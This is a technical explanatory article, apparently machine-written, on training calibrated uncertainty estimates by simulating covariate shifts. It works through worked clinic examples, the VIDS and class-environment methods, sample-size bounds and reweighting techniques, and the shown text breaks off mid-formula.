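# Training uncertainty estimates on simulated covariate shifts

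## Why confidence becomes unreliable when inputs change

Many machine-learning models attach a confidence to each prediction. A diagnostic model, for example, may output "heart disease" with a probability of 0.9. That number is useful only if about nine in ten predictions at that level are right. This is often true for patients like those in the training data, but often not for other patients. Training uncertainty estimates on simulated covariate shifts is a family of methods meant to prevent this failure. A developer makes many artificial datasets with differing inputs and uses all of them to train the part of the model that produces the confidence. The hope is that the confidence will also be reliable under real differences that nobody foresaw.

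### Covariate shift

Write $x$ for the inputs and $y$ for the outcome. Their joint distribution splits into two factors, $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$: how often each kind of input occurs, and how likely each outcome is once the input is known. Under covariate shift the first factor changes between training and use while the other stays the same:

$$p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{use}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{use}}(y \mid x).$$

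Suppose a clinic trains a model on adults to predict whether a patient has a heart condition from measurements such as age, build and heart rate, and then uses it on children. Children have different measurements, so the input distribution $p(x)$ changes. If patients with the same measurements still have the same risk, only $p(x)$ changes.

If age is removed from the inputs, $p(y \mid x)$ changes between adults and children. A resting heart rate of 130 is ordinary in a baby and a warning sign in an adult, so the same $x$ now carries a different risk in each group. This problem is harder than covariate shift because unlabelled records from the children's ward cannot reveal it. Putting age back into $x$ makes it a covariate shift again. The kind of shift a clinic faces therefore depends partly on what it records, and real shifts often mix both kinds.

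*VIDS-Seg* (Fischer and Özkan Elsen, 2026) trained three kinds of model to outline the left ventricle in heart ultrasounds of adults, then ran them on 5,796 images of children. The Dice score, which measures overlap with the experts' outlines (1 is perfect), stayed above 0.90 for every age group from toddlers to teenagers. For infants it fell to about 0.84 or 0.85 with all three models. "Children" was too coarse a label for the shift, because most of the drop in accuracy occurred in the first year of life.

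Here, "environment" means a dataset, or a pair of training and test sets, drawn from one input distribution. The adult clinic and the infant ward are different environments.

### Calibration error

A model is calibrated if, among all predictions with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy. The usual estimate, the expected calibration error or ECE, sorts $N$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_S$ by confidence and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

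$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\bigr|.$$

Here are invented figures for the clinic, with 100 adults and 100 children:

| Patients | Confidence | Cases | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.90 | 60 | 54 (0.90) | 0.00 |
| Adults | 0.60 | 40 | 24 (0.60) | 0.00 |
| Children | 0.90 | 60 | 45 (0.75) | 0.15 |
| Children | 0.60 | 40 | 20 (0.50) | 0.10 |

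The ECE is 0 for adults and $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.13$ for children. Average confidence stayed at 78% while accuracy fell from 78% to 65%, so the doctors had no warning of the drop. The drop in accuracy alone would not have been a calibration failure.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out a weakness of ECE: a model that gives every patient the overall disease rate as their probability is perfectly calibrated but useless. Researchers therefore usually report ECE alongside accuracy or a measure such as the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities), which also penalises uninformative predictions.

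If the model had learned $p(y \mid x)$ exactly for every $x$, a change in $p(x)$ alone could not hurt its calibration. But calibration is an average over patients, so a model can be well calibrated because its errors cancel, and a different mix of patients can stop them from cancelling. Suppose 48 of the 60 adults at confidence 0.90 are of average build, and the model is correct for 45 of them. The other 12 are small, and it is correct for 9. That makes 54 of 60, exactly 0.90. The children are all small, so the model is correct for the same three quarters of them, which gives the 45 of 60 in the table.

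Infants are a harder case. No adult resembles them, so no one could have found the error beforehand by checking a small group of adults.

### Noise and lack of data

Two patients with identical measurements can have different outcomes. This uncertainty, called aleatoric, comes from noise, and data from more patients of the same kind does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. For example, several relations between measurements and disease may fit the adult records equally well but give different predictions for children. Records of children would resolve this uncertainty. Under covariate shift, the epistemic part should grow.

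Bayesian statistics offers a way to compute it. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the model, for a neural network its weights, and let $\mathcal{D}$ be the training data. One starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, which gives the plausibility of each parameter value before any data. Multiplying it by the probability of the observed outcomes gives, up to a constant, the posterior $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$. For a new patient $x^*$ the posterior predictive distribution then averages the predictions of all plausible parameter values:

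$$p(y^* \mid x^*, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\; d\theta.$$

Its variance splits along the same line as the two kinds of uncertainty:

$$\text{Var}(y^* \mid x^*, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\bigl[\text{Var}(y^* \mid x^*, \theta)\bigr] + \text{Var}_{\theta}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[y^* \mid x^*, \theta]\bigr).$$

The first term is the noise that would remain even if $\theta$ were known. The second measures how much the predictions for this patient vary across plausible values of $\theta$.

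### Why a Bayesian network can stay certain far from its data

In the integral, $x^*$ appears only in the prediction $p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta)$. The posterior over parameters is fixed before the new patient arrives, so it is the same for a forty-year-old and a newborn. Fischer and Özkan Elsen conclude that such a model cannot raise its uncertainty for an input far from the training data. Slavutsky and Blei (2025) make nearly the same claim in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, and their method, VIDS, addresses this limitation with a posterior that depends on $x^*$.

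Predictive uncertainty can still rise for newborns even though the posterior is fixed, because parameter values in the posterior that give similar predictions for adults may give different ones for newborns. But nothing guarantees that their predictions for newborns will differ.

A simplified version of an example from Slavutsky and Blei shows what decides the matter. Let a logistic regression have two inputs, a test result $x_1$ and a flag $x_2$ that is 0 for adults and 1 for children:

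$$\text{logit}\; p(y = 1 \mid x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2.$$

Every training patient has $x_2 = 0$, so $\beta_2$ drops out of every training prediction and the data carry no information about it. If the prior treats the three coefficients as independent, the posterior for $\beta_2$ is the same as its prior. Suppose an adult has a logit of 2.2, which is a probability of 0.90, and a child has the same test result. Under a narrow prior on $\beta_2$, centred on zero with standard deviation 0.1, moving $\beta_2$ one standard deviation either way gives the child a probability between 0.89 and 0.91. Under a wide prior with standard deviation 3, the range is 0.31 to 0.99. The adult data support both ranges equally, so the model's confidence about children depends on the prior, which someone may have chosen just for convenience in training.

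In a neural network, the same choice is hard to see because it is encoded in thousands or millions of weights. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, isolate it in a thought experiment where the model contains only two hypotheses, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input. Enough data from a limited region will rule out $h$. The posterior then puts all its mass on $g$, so epistemic uncertainty is zero everywhere, including regions with no data. This is correct Bayesian inference, and the certainty is justified if $g$ also describes those regions, but the data cannot establish whether it does.

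Some Bayesian models do become less certain far from their training data. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions, with a kernel that sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. With the common RBF kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 / 2\ell^2)$, the correlation fades with distance, so far from the training data the observations have almost no effect and the variance returns to its prior level. D'Angelo and Henning tested whether ordinary network designs share this property. They used infinitely wide networks, which are equivalent to Gaussian processes and allow exact inference, to rule out poor approximation as the cause of any failure. For common designs, the uncertainty did not follow the density of the data, and finite networks behaved similarly. D'Angelo and Henning also suspect a trade-off, in which prior knowledge that helps a network generalise beyond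 its data tends to make it confident there too.

### How large the problem is in practice

In the classic measurement, Ovadia and colleagues trained image classifiers on clean pictures and tested them on pictures with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, each at five intensities. They compared a plain network with several remedies, including approximate Bayesian networks, ensembles of ten separately trained networks, and temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out clean data. Calibration worsened for every method as the shift grew.

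Good calibration on clean data usually did not carry over to distorted data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the plain network's median ECE over the distorted test sets was 0.127, and on the worst quarter of them it was 0.288 or more. Temperature scaling reduced these figures to 0.049 and 0.180, and the ensemble reduced them to 0.037 and 0.110. Stochastic variational inference, a Bayesian approximation, reached 0.064 and 0.187.

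Those were the networks of 2019. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images and seven from everyday photographs; one was a random baseline. The team froze each encoder, trained a simple classifier on top with clean satellite and aerial images from four datasets, and then covered the test images with artificial cloud, from about a fifth of the pixels at severity 1 to all of them at severity 5. Mean ECE rose as follows:

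| Encoders | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial | 0.034 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.038 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

Mean accuracy across the 16 encoders fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 at severity 3 and 0.15 at severity 5. Low accuracy is expected when solid cloud hides the landscape, and the models' confidence should fall with it, but almost every model was overconfident. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images did not help the satellite group at severity 3, where ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403. Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

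*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), however, reports that current image models had lower ECE on distorted photographs than on clean ones, while older models got worse as expected. Shift still raised confidence relative to accuracy in all of them. The likely explanation is that some of the newer models start out underconfident, so the increase initially brings them closer to calibration. If so, the improvement depends on that starting point and isn't a reliable safeguard.

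Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks with real shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, though still imperfectly. Fixes that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on unshifted data. Roschewitz and colleagues also caution that findings on artificial distortions may not hold for real shifts. This applies to the blur and cloud figures above. For language models, *CALIBER* (2026) describes a training method that improves calibration on question sets unlike its training problems, though visible errors remain.

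### Training on simulated shifts

Ordinary training draws its test cases from the same distribution as its training cases. Nothing in the procedure penalises false confidence about unfamiliar patients, because there are none. The remedy is to supply some:

1. From the labelled adult records, make many synthetic environments, that is, environments built on purpose to imitate a shift. One might hold mostly small patients, another mostly fast heart rates, a third blurred scans. A program that generates whole datasets can serve as well.
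2. In each environment, predict the outcomes in its test set and score the predicted probabilities against the known answers. Adjust the part of the model that produces the uncertainty so that the scores improve across all the environments.
3. Use the result on the children, whose outcomes nobody has yet recorded.

This is a form of meta-training: training one model across many environments so that it does well on environments it has not met. If $\gamma$ stands for the adjustable parameters and $L_e(\gamma)$ for the loss in environment $e$, the basic aim is to minimise the average loss over environments,

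$$\min_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{e}\bigl[L_e(\gamma)\bigr].$$

Ordinary training averages over patients, whereas training on simulated shifts treats a whole environment as the unit, and the children's ward is one more environment. Methods differ in what they adjust. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (Tomani, Gruber and colleagues, 2020) leaves the network unchanged and refits only its confidence scores, using images altered with random noise. VIDS trains a network that outputs a distribution over parameters for each new input.

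In ordinary training, a sample of patients is informative about the next patient only if that patient comes from the same population and the sample is large enough. Training on simulated shifts relies on similar assumptions about environments. First, the simulated shifts must resemble the real ones, but resampling adult records cannot produce an infant's record. Second, there must be enough simulated environments. Random samples of adults may only rarely be as skewed as a ward full of small patients, and a few dozen samples may not include such a shift.

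## Small random subsamples as simulated shifts, and how many are needed

The simplest way to create synthetic environments is to sample from the training set. A small random sample of adult patients rarely has exactly the same mix as the full set of records, and VIDS uses these chance differences as its simulated shifts. The developer does not have to guess which characteristic will change, because random sampling varies all of them. Severe shifts are rare among such samples, so whether any appear depends heavily on how many samples the developer draws and how small they are.

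### Drawing the environments

Slavutsky and Blei draw $L$ pairs of datasets from a training set of $N$ labelled cases. Each pair forms one synthetic environment, with $n$ cases on the training side and $m$ on the test side. They draw every case uniformly at random with replacement, so the same patient can appear twice.

The bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much a result would vary from one sample to the next, uses the same kind of resampling. It relies on most resamples resembling the population. Slavutsky and Blei describe their scheme as an inverse bootstrap because they are interested in the improbable resamples that differ from the population.

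How far a sample strays depends on its size. If a group makes up a share $p$ of the training set, its share in a random sample of $m$ cases has the standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

In percentage points, this gives:

| Sample size $m$ | Group with a 40% share | Group with a 10% share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 11.0 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

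If one in ten adults at a clinic is small, a random sample of 20 contains two small patients on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3, so samples with none or with four are common. A sample of 5,000 contains 500 on average, with a standard deviation of 21, so its mix is nearly the same as the clinic's.

VIDS draws new environments at every training step. The settings in its experiments were:

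| Experiment | Training set | $n$ | $m$ | Environments per step | Steps | Environments in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | 500 | 500 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 900 |
| Distorted photographs | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20 | 10 | 25 | 250 |
| Faces | 500 | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Regression on tables | varies | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 150 | 1,500 |

In the first three rows, $n$ is the size of the training set or twice that, so the training sample keeps nearly the original mix and only the small test sample differs much from it. Each environment in effect pairs the clinic's usual records with a small, slightly unusual group of test patients.

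However, many of those test patients are also on the training side. A given record has a chance of $1-(1-1/N)^N \approx 0.63$ of being there when $n = N$, and 0.86 when $n = 2N$. The two sides differ in how often each kind of patient occurs. This is called reweighting, a shift in which existing kinds of input become more or less frequent and no new kinds appear.

### An earlier version that samples whole classes

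Slavutsky had already used the idea on a related problem. In *Class Distribution Shifts in Zero-Shot Learning*, Slavutsky and Benjamini (2023) trained models to decide whether two pictures show the same class, such as the same person, when that class did not occur in training. If a face-recognition system is used in a neighbourhood with a different population, the mix of pairs it receives as input changes. Slavutsky and Benjamini assume that nobody knows in advance which attribute will change, such as hair colour or age, so the developer cannot correct for the change by giving some people more weight.

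Their method samples in two stages:

1. Draw $k$ classes at random from the training classes.
2. For each of these classes, draw $r$ pairs of pictures from within it and $r$ pairs that combine it with another of the drawn classes.

The result is one environment, and the procedure builds many of them in every training step. The first stage creates the shift by limiting each environment to a few people. Forty pairs drawn from the whole collection could show up to eighty people, whose mix would be close to the average, while forty pairs drawn from two people show only those two, who may well share an unusual attribute. If two of six classes are of a minority type, four of the 20 ways to choose three classes include both of them, so the minority becomes the majority in a fifth of the environments.

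Slavutsky and Benjamini tested this on two image datasets, with two classes per environment. In the butterfly dataset, 10% of the species in training belonged to the family Nymphalidae and the rest to the Lycaenidae; at test time, 90% were Nymphalidae. Each training step used 200 environments. In the celebrity face dataset, 5% of the people were blond in training and 95% at test time, and each step used 150 environments. To choose the training settings without using the real attribute, they made up a substitute by ranking the examples along the main direction of variation in the data and treating the top 10% as the minority.

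The measure was the AUC, the probability that the model places two pictures of the same class closer together than two pictures of different classes. Guessing gives 0.5. The full method adds a penalty for differences in AUC between environments.

| Data | Training | Original mix | Shifted mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | Ordinary | 0.869 | 0.786 |
| Butterflies | Environments with penalty | 0.872 | 0.838 |
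| Faces | Ordinary | 0.826 | 0.666 |
| Faces | Environments with penalty | 0.836 | 0.697 |

Both improvements under shift were statistically significant, with adjusted p-values of 0.038 and 0.006. On butterflies, the method recovered more than half of the AUC lost under shift, though results varied considerably between repetitions (a standard deviation of 0.049). On faces, it recovered about a fifth. AUC measures how well a model ranks pairs, so neither experiment tests whether stated confidence is accurate.

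An experiment on simulated data tested the sampling separately from the penalty. Some features separated the classes well for the majority type, others did so for the minority type, and a third group worked moderately well for both. Ordinary training relied on the majority's features. With a 10% minority in training and the proportions reversed at test time, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.808, sampling by environment without a penalty reached 0.810, and sampling with the penalty reached 0.838. With a 5% minority, the AUCs were 0.731, 0.727 and 0.767. With a 30% minority, all three were about 0.88, which left little room for improvement.

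Sampling alone did almost nothing, which is unsurprising. Every class has the same chance of entering an environment, so the average loss over many random environments is roughly the ordinary training loss. Pairs of minority classes appear in clumps, but no more often than before. A skewed environment gets extra influence only if the training objective also depends on differences between environments. The same is true of VIDS, whose test inputs, averaged over all environments, follow the original training distribution. On the real data, however, sampling without a penalty brought a significant gain on faces (adjusted p-value 0.015), though not on butterflies (0.77).

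### Counting environments of classes

A model can learn to tell minority classes apart only if it meets pairs of them. Slavutsky and Benjamini therefore calculate how many environments one needs so that, with probability $1-\alpha$, at least one contains two or more minority classes. Let $N_c$ be the number of training classes and $\rho$ the smallest minority share that the developer wants to protect. Let $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ be the probabilities that an environment contains no minority class and exactly one. Then $n$ environments all fail with probability $(\phi_0+\phi_1)^n$, and setting this equal to $\alpha$ gives

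$$n = \frac{\log \alpha}{\log(\phi_0+\phi_1)}, \qquad \phi_0 = \frac{\binom{(1-\rho)N_c}{k}}{\binom{N_c}{k}}, \qquad \phi_1 = \frac{\rho N_c \binom{(1-\rho)N_c}{k-1}}{\binom{N_c}{k}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of environments, whereas in VIDS it is the size of the training side. The formula for $\phi_1$ corrects a misprint in the published version. An environment with one minority class has room for $k-1$ majority classes, but the published formula counts the ways to choose $k$. With 100 classes, a 10% minority and $k=2$, the published formula gives 8.1, which cannot be a probability, while the corrected one gives 0.18.

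When there are many classes and $k=2$, a 10% minority fills both places with probability 0.01. The formula then gives 69 environments for $\alpha = 0.5$, close to the 68 used in the simulations, and 299 for $\alpha = 0.05$. An $\alpha$ as high as 0.5 is acceptable because it applies to a single training step, and a run has many. After ten steps, the chance of having drawn no minority pair is about one in a thousand.

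The same arithmetic applies to the image experiments. With 200 environments and a 10% minority, about 87% of training steps on butterflies included at least one environment with two minority species. With 150 environments and 5% blond people, only about 31% of training steps on faces included at least one environment with two blond people. This may be one reason the gain on faces was smaller, though the datasets differ in many other ways. In both experiments, the method reduced the training loss mainly on pairs of different minority classes, which supports the choice of criterion.

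### Why some subsample will match

VIDS has a more demanding aim. Slavutsky and Blei prove that if one draws enough simulated test sets, at least one will resemble the whole shifted population.

To state this, divide the possible inputs into $k$ bins, such as combinations of age band and build. Let $p(i)$ be the share of training cases in bin $i$ and $p^*(i)$ the share in the population where the model will be used. The distance between two mixes is the sum of the absolute differences over the bins,

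$$\lVert p - p^* \rVert_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{k} |p(i) - p^*(i)|.$$

A distance of 0.2 means that moving 10% of the patients to different bins could turn one mix into the other. The proposition applies when every bin that occurs in use also occurs in training. In that case, for any tolerance $\epsilon > 0$ and any failure probability $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, there are numbers $m$ and $L$ such that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, at least one of $L$ independent random samples of size $m$ from the training set has a mix within $\epsilon$ of $p^*$.

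**Choosing the sample size.** In a sample of $m$ cases every share is a multiple of $1/m$, so most target mixes are out of reach and one has to aim for a nearby one. Let $m = \lceil 2(k-1)/\epsilon \rceil$. Round each of the first $k-1$ target shares down to a multiple of $1/m$ and give the remainder to the last bin. Call the result $q$. For example, with three bins, $\epsilon = 0.4$ and a target of 25%, 35% and 40%, $m$ is 10 and $q$ is 20%, 30% and 50%. Each of the first $k-1$ shares is off by at most $1/m$ and the last by at most $(k-1)/m$, so

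$$\lVert q - p^* \rVert_1 \le \frac{2(k-1)}{m} \le \epsilon.$$

The last bin must contain training cases because it receives the remainder, and samples can only include kinds of patients found in the training data. The proof omits this condition, but one can always number the bins to satisfy it.

**The chance of hitting $q$.** This step uses a tool from information theory called the method of types. The "type" of a sequence, as Weissman and Inan (2015), in *EE376A Information Theory Lecture 13*, define it, is the vector of shares with which each symbol occurs. Here the symbols are bins. All sequences of $m$ draws with type $q$ have the same probability under $p$, namely

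$$\prod_{i=1}^{k} p(i)^{m q(i)} = e^{-m\,[H(q) + \text{KL}(q\|p)]},$$

where $H(q) = -\sum_i q(i)\ln q(i)$ is the entropy of $q$ and $\text{KL}(q\|p) = \sum_i q(i) \ln \frac{q(i)}{p(i)}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is zero when the two mixes are equal and grows as they move apart.

It remains to count the sequences of type $q$. Suppose for a moment that one drew from $q$ instead of $p$. Each of these sequences would then have probability $e^{-mH(q)}$, and $q$ would be the most likely type. There are at most $(m+1)^k$ types, because, as the lecture notes *Method of types and strong typicality* point out, each of the $k$ counts can take only $m+1$ values. The most likely of them must have a probability of at least $1/(m+1)^k$. So there are at least $e^{mH(q)}/(m+1)^k$ sequences of type $q$. Multiplying this number by the probability of each under $p$ cancels the entropy:

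$$P(\hat p = q) \;\ge\; \xi = \frac{e^{-m\,\text{KL}(q\|p)}}{(m+1)^k}.$$

**Repeating the draw.** The chance that all $L$ samples miss $q$ is at most $(1-\xi)^L$. This is no more than $\alpha$ once

$$L \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-\xi)},$$

which completes the proof. For small $\xi$ the right-hand side is close to

$$\frac{1}{\xi}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} = (m+1)^k\, e^{m\,\text{KL}(q\|p)} \ln\frac{1}{\alpha},$$

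and never exceeds it. Slavutsky and Blei give a slightly smaller expression as the upper limit, but the inequality they use runs the other way and yields a lower limit. The difference is negligible in practice. They also summarise the growth of $L$ as $(1/\epsilon)^k e^{1/\epsilon}$, and this does matter, because the exponent is really about $2(k-1)\,\text{KL}(q\|p)/\epsilon$. For a severe shift that can be several times larger than $1/\epsilon$.

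Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.01 for more certainty raises $L$ by only about half, but $L$ grows exponentially with the divergence. The divergence depends on $p^*$, which is unknown beforehand, so a developer can calculate $L$ only for an assumed shift.

### A mild shift and a severe one

Two bins are enough to show how much the severity matters. Let $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, which gives $m = 10$.

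Suppose first that the training set has 60% average-sized and 40% small patients, and the children's ward has the reverse. A random sample of ten training patients is close enough to the ward if it contains five, six or seven small patients. The probabilities are 0.201, 0.111 and 0.042, for a total of 0.355. Seven such samples give more than a 95% chance that at least one is close enough, since $0.645^7 < 0.05$.

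If the training set instead has 90% average-sized and 10% small patients, and the ward again has the reverse, the sample must contain eight, nine or ten small patients. The probability of that is 0.00000037, so it takes about 8 million draws to reach the same 95%.

| | 60/40 to 40/60 | 90/10 to 10/90 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one sample is close enough | 0.355 | $3.7 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Draws needed to come within 0.2 | 7 | 8.0 million |
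| Draws needed to hit the target mix exactly | 26 | 333 million |
| Draws according to the bound | 815 | 15.6 billion |

The bound is far too pessimistic because it counts only samples that match $q$ exactly, ignoring others within the tolerance, and because it allows for 121 possible types when a sample of ten from two bins has only 11. But the bound does not cause the gap between the two columns, since that gap, as a ratio, is even wider for hitting the target exactly than for coming within 0.2.

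The image experiments in VIDS are examples of the severe case. For the distorted photographs, 10% of the training images and 90% of the test images had a distortion. For the faces, the share with an attribute such as pale skin fell from 90% in training to 10% in testing. VIDS used $m = 20$, so a test side needs at least 16 minority images to come within 0.2 of the new mix. Getting one with 95% probability would take about 9 trillion draws. Training on faces used 500 draws. The chance that any of them came close enough is about one in six billion, and the chance that any was at least half minority is about 0.4%. The most skewed of them typically had seven minority images out of 20, and the most skewed of the 250 draws for the distorted photographs typically had six.

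Slavutsky and Blei report that VIDS had the best accuracy in these experiments, but the proposition cannot explain that result. Either milder shifts were enough to improve accuracy, or the gain came from another part of the method.

### Small samples stray further but are coarser

Smaller samples make severe shifts far more likely. With the same tolerance and the same 95%, the number of draws changes with $m$ as follows:

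| $m$ | 60/40 to 40/60 | 90/10 to 10/90 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 6,511 |
| 10 | 7 | 8.0 million |
| 20 | 11 | 9.2 trillion |
| 50 | 30 | $8 \times 10^{30}$ |

Every increase in sample size makes the results much worse for the severe shift, but for the mild shift, samples of ten work better than samples of five. A sample of five has only one acceptable mix (three small patients), while a sample of ten has three acceptable mixes.

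In the extreme case, a sample can be a single small patient. Such a sample is within 0.2 of a ward where 90% of patients are small, and 29 draws suffice to find one. The class method does essentially this with $k=2$, using an environment of two blond people to stand in for a population that is 95% blond. This loses nothing when there are only two bins. But one patient has one age, one heart rate and one diagnosis, and cannot represent how these vary across a ward. A single case is also a poor guide to a model's performance. Even with 20 patients per sample, the measured accuracy of a model with a true accuracy of 80% varies by about 9 points from sample to sample without any shift.

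Finer descriptions of the patients require larger samples. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ bins, and with $\epsilon = 0.2$ the proposition sets $m$ at 10,230. That is twice the largest training set in the image experiments, and samples of that size hardly stray. One could be content with less and require only that each characteristic separately has about the right share. Suppose the characteristics are independent and each moves from 60/40 to 40/60. A sample of ten then succeeds on all of them with probability $0.355^j$ for $j$ characteristics:

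| Characteristics that shift together | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws needed for 95% | 7 | 66 | 533 | about 95,000 |

Random subsampling suits mild shifts in a few characteristics. A real change of population, such as from adults to children, tends to shift many characteristics at once. If those characteristics are correlated, as height and weight are, they also shift together in the subsamples, so fewer subsamples are needed.

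### Patients that no subsample contains

The most restrictive assumption is the one about support, that every bin in use also occurs in training. Suppose the clinic has no infants on record, and infants make up a share $\delta$ of the new ward. Every subsample lacks that share and has an equal surplus in other bins, so its distance from the ward is at least $2\delta$. If 30% of the ward's patients are infants, the distance is at least 0.6.

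Slavutsky and Blei propose to discard the bins without training cases, rescale the others to sum to one, and apply the proposition to those. They allow this when the full training set is already within $\epsilon$ of the new population, but then there is hardly any shift left to simulate. The argument also works under the weaker condition that $\epsilon$ is larger than $2\delta$, with a tolerance of $\epsilon - 2\delta$ for the remaining bins. This extends the guarantee to severe reweighting combined with a few unfamiliar patients, but not to a population made up mostly of unfamiliar patients, such as a ward full of infants.

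Whether the assumption holds also depends on the bins, which appear only in the proof, since VIDS itself never sorts patients into bins. If one bin holds everyone below a certain height, then short adults and infants share it, and the assumption holds even though the samples will contain only short adults. Narrower bins would separate the infants from the short adults, but then the assumption fails.

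### A matching environment is not yet a calibrated model

The proposition concerns only the inputs of a single sample, not the model. Slavutsky and Blei note that nobody can tell which environment is the matching one, so they train VIDS to perform well on all of them. Training may not achieve this, because one matching environment among thousands barely changes the average loss, and a model can do well on average while remaining overconfident in that environment.

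Good calibration on the matching environment would not guarantee good calibration in the ward either. With a tolerance of 0.2, up to 10% of the patients may be in the wrong bins. Even if the model's accuracy within each bin were the same in the sample and in the ward, its overall accuracy could differ by up to 10 points, nearly as much as the 13-point drop in the clinic example.

On the other hand, a matching environment may not be necessary. Suppose the model has an average loss of $a$ on average-sized patients and $b$ on small ones. In an environment where a share $s$ is small, the expected loss is

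$$(1-s)\,a + s\,b,$$

a straight line in $s$. If the loss is the same at 10% and at 30% small patients, then $a = b$, and it is also the same at 90%. Mild chance shifts could in this way prepare a model for a severe one, provided the small patients in the ward resemble the small adults on record. The equality has to be nearly exact, though. A difference in loss of 0.02 between shares of 10% and 30% becomes 0.08 between 10% and 90%, and with 20 patients per environment a difference of 0.02 is easily lost in the noise. Equal losses can also be equally bad, if the model is just as overconfident about one group as about the other.

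## Which simulated shifts are plausible

Random subsampling leaves it to chance which characteristics change. A developer who expects a particular change, such as older patients, a new scanner or heavy snow, can simulate it directly and choose its severity, but the simulation then has to be accurate. It can be wrong because inputs like the simulated ones never occur, or because the labels no longer fit the altered inputs. Either error can train a model to be uncertain about the wrong inputs.

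### Reweighting existing records

The simplest way to build a chosen shift is to weight the records. If a group $g$ has the share $p(g)$ in the training set and should have the share $p^*(g)$, each member gets the weight

$$w = \frac{p^*(g)}{p(g)}.$$

To turn a clinic with 10% small adults into one with 90%, each small adult gets a weight of 9 and everyone else 1/9. Random sampling would almost never produce that mix. But weights add no information. The effective sample size,

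$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

estimates how many unweighted records would give an equally precise average. For 5,000 records with these weights it is 616, because nearly everything depends on the 500 small adults. If nobody recorded a suitable attribute, a clustering algorithm can group similar records, and the developer can change the shares of the clusters instead.

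Each record keeps its own outcome, so the labels stay correct. But as with age in the clinic example, the result is a covariate shift only if the model's inputs reveal the attribute.

Exponential tilting moves a feature gradually. Its weights are

$$w(x) \propto \exp(b \cdot x),$$

where $b$ holds one number per feature and a positive number favours high values. If heart rates follow a normal distribution with mean 75 and standard deviation 10, $b = 0.1$ moves the mean to 85 and leaves the spread unchanged. Of all distributions with that mean, the tilted one has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original. For a yes-or-no feature, tilting adds $b$ to the logit of its share, so $b = 2.2$ turns 10% into 50%. van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, use this logit shift to test models on simulated data.

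Tilting soon runs out of data. With a normal distribution, a move of $d$ standard deviations multiplies the effective sample size by $e^{-d^2}$:

| Mean heart rate | 75 | 85 | 95 | 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective records out of 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,839 | 92 | 0.6 |

A value below one means that a single extreme record would dominate in practice. The simulation cannot produce a ward of infants with heart rates around 130.

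Worst-case reweighting does not require the developer to name a feature. An algorithm searches all distributions within a distance $r$ of the data for the one on which the model does worst:

$$\max_{q:\; D(q,\,p)\, \le\, r} \; \mathbb{E}_q[\text{loss}].$$

Training against this maximum is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the solution is again a tilt, with weights proportional to $\exp(\text{loss}/\tau)$, where $\tau$ decreases as $r$ increases. This favours records that the model gets wrong, including some where the patient merely had an unlikely outcome or the data contain a typing error. Giving these records more weight changes $p(y \mid x)$. For a pure covariate shift, the weights may depend only on $x$.

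The worst case also represents a real population poorly, because hospitals don't select patients by how badly a model does on them. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested 45 methods on natural shifts in eight tabular datasets and found that robust methods, including DRO, did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and its settings mattered more than the set of distributions DRO searched.

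### Making new inputs

Moving and stretching the data can produce heart rates that no adult on record has:

$$x' = \mu + a\,(x - \mu) + s,$$

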